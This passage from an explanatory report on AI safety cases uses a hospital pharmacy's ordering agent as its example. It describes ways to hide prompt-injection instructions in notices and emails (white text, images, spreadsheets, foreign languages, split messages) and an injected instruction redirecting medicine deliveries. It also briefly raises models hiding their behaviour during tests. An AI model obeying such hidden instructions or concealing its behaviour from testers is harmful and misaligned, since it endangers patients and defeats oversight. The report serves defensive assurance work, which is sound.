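Feffer also measures the quality of detection by robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or change the signal, and precision is how well the signal distinguishes attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for a particular file name may be precise, but an attacker can rename the file.

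The same questions apply to an email filter at the pharmacy. An attacker could hide an instruction in white text, an image, an attached spreadsheet or a foreign language, or split it between two notices. A filter that detects only white text covers one of these five methods, but it may stop fewer than a fifth of attacks, because an attacker who learns about the filter will choose another method.

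Precision can be low even when a filter seems accurate. Suppose a filter flags 90% of malicious notices and 1% of ordinary ones, and one notice in 10,000 is malicious. For every 10,000 notices, the filter would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms.

MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 detection rules for Windows and also found that ATT&CK labels do not show the depth or quality of coverage. The Center has released a calculator that scores such rules automatically, using a catalogue of implementations and standard ratings for each kind of signal. Its scores estimate what the rules should detect, so a team still needs to try the attacks. Its signal data come from Windows logs, so the pharmacy would need its own list of implementations. Any such list covers only known methods. If researchers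 found a ninth, coverage would fall from 2/8 to 2/9 even if the rules stayed the same.

### Changes to the model or tools

A safety case can also become wrong when the system changes. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, whereas another company may update the model inside an AI application without the application owner's control. The top claim in their "continuous-evolution" pattern is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The supporting evidence includes a formal procedure for making changes, a comparison with the previous version, and safety measurements that stay within preset limits.

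In this pattern, an update passes the comparison if there is "no statistically significant degradation", which can be misleading when tests are small. Suppose none of 300 hidden instructions succeeded against the old model and three of 300 succeed against the new one. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the 95% upper bound on the success rate has risen from about 1% to about 2.6%. A safer test would set the largest acceptable increase in the success rate in advance and require evidence that the actual increase is smaller. Lee and colleagues do this in another pattern, which compares an AI system with an existing process.

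A new tool can increase the risk even if attacks succeed no more often than before. For example, if the ordering tool can now change delivery addresses, a hidden instruction could make it send medicines to a thief. The old test results might still be accurate, but they would not cover this effect.

The hospital should decide in advance which events will reopen which parts of the safety case:

| Event | What to check first |
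|---|---|
| New version of the model | Test results and the supplier's claims |
| New tool, or a new permission for an existing tool | Parts list, consequences and residual risk |
| New source of documents | Parts list and threats list |
| Newly published attack, or new edition of a catalogue | Threats list, then the controls |
| Incident or near miss | The subclaim that failed, and other rows that rely on the same control |
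| Pharmacists begin to dismiss more alarms | Whether the controls still work |
| Hospital reduces its spare stock | Residual risk |

AMLAS requires engineers to repeat its deployment stage for every update to the learned component, and to monitor important assumptions while the system runs. In one example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. The pharmacy's program could check the model's version each morning and stop automatic ordering if that version differs from the one in the safety case. This would work only if the supplier gives each version a distinct name.

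### Modular cases and suppliers' claims

The hospital cannot write the whole safety case because it did not train the model. GSN lets engineers divide a case into modules that different organisations can write. Habli and colleagues give the example of an aviation case with separate modules for ground and airborne equipment. The pharmacy's case could have one module for the ordering system and another for the language model, written by the model's developer.

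A supplier's claim usually depends on conditions. For example, the developer might claim that the model ignores instructions in any text marked as a document, as long as the customer's program marks the text correctly. The hospital can use this claim only if it shows that its program marks text correctly. If the program adds shortage notices to the prompt without marking them, the claim does not support the hospital's argument.

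For the hidden-instruction row, the hospital would need the developer to provide claims about:

- which version of the model it tested, and how much notice it will give before changing that version
- who could alter the training data or the model's parameters, and what prevents them
- how often prompt injection succeeded in tests, how many attempts the testers made, what access they had and which tools the agent could use
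- how quickly it will tell customers about incidents and newly discovered weaknesses

The claims also have to match the hazard. Suppose the developer reports that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests. An instruction to leave one antibiotic off this week's order looks harmless, so the figure has little bearing on the pharmacy's problem.

General-purpose models make such mismatches more likely because their developers do not know every use in advance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) note in *What's Your Context* that developing these models can be too complex for established assurance methods to work.

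If the developer will not provide the claims, the hospital can design the system to need fewer of them. AMLAS allows engineers to place weaker requirements on a learned component when conventional components provide redundancy. The hospital could assume that the model might write any draft, and rely on the fixed program and the pharmacist to stop a dangerous one. The safety case would then need much stronger evidence that those two controls work.

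Dividing a case into modules can also hide a shared weakness. Suppose the hospital buys an email filter from a different company, and that filter uses the same language model as the ordering agent. Each supplier's module might be accurate, but the same hidden instruction could work on both products. Whoever combines the modules has to check which underlying components the products share.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

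Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to publish safety cases. Researchers disagree about how well the method suits these models. The hospital can describe where its agent works and limit what the agent can do, but a model's developer has to consider almost any use. Most work on frontier safety cases therefore concentrates on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

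In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and others write that a developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. They rate 16 example arguments by how practical they are, how much confidence they could provide, and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three. An argument that one model is unable to cause a catastrophe may not hold for the next model.

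Supporters can argue that a safety case states a claim and its evidence openly, so that outsiders can look for defeaters. Critics can reply that safety cases have a mixed record even for conventional systems. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that organisations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. A review after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

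Another proposal is for developers to publish risk reports instead, as in "Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases", a piece that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites. A safety case has to support the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe, which may encourage its writers to look for favourable evidence. A risk report can conclude that the risk is high, which matters if competition leads a company to release a model it cannot show to be safe.

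Habli and colleagues propose dividing the work between the developer and the organisation that uses the model. The developer would provide strong evidence that the model does not behave in ways that would be worrying in any setting, such as hiding its behaviour during tests. The safety assessment would follow once somebody knew where the model would operate. The developer could then map attacks to the model's safeguards, and the hospital could map them to the ordering system. The developer's mapping would also be useful in a risk report, because a report can list an attack that no safeguard stops and does not have to argue that the risk is acceptable.
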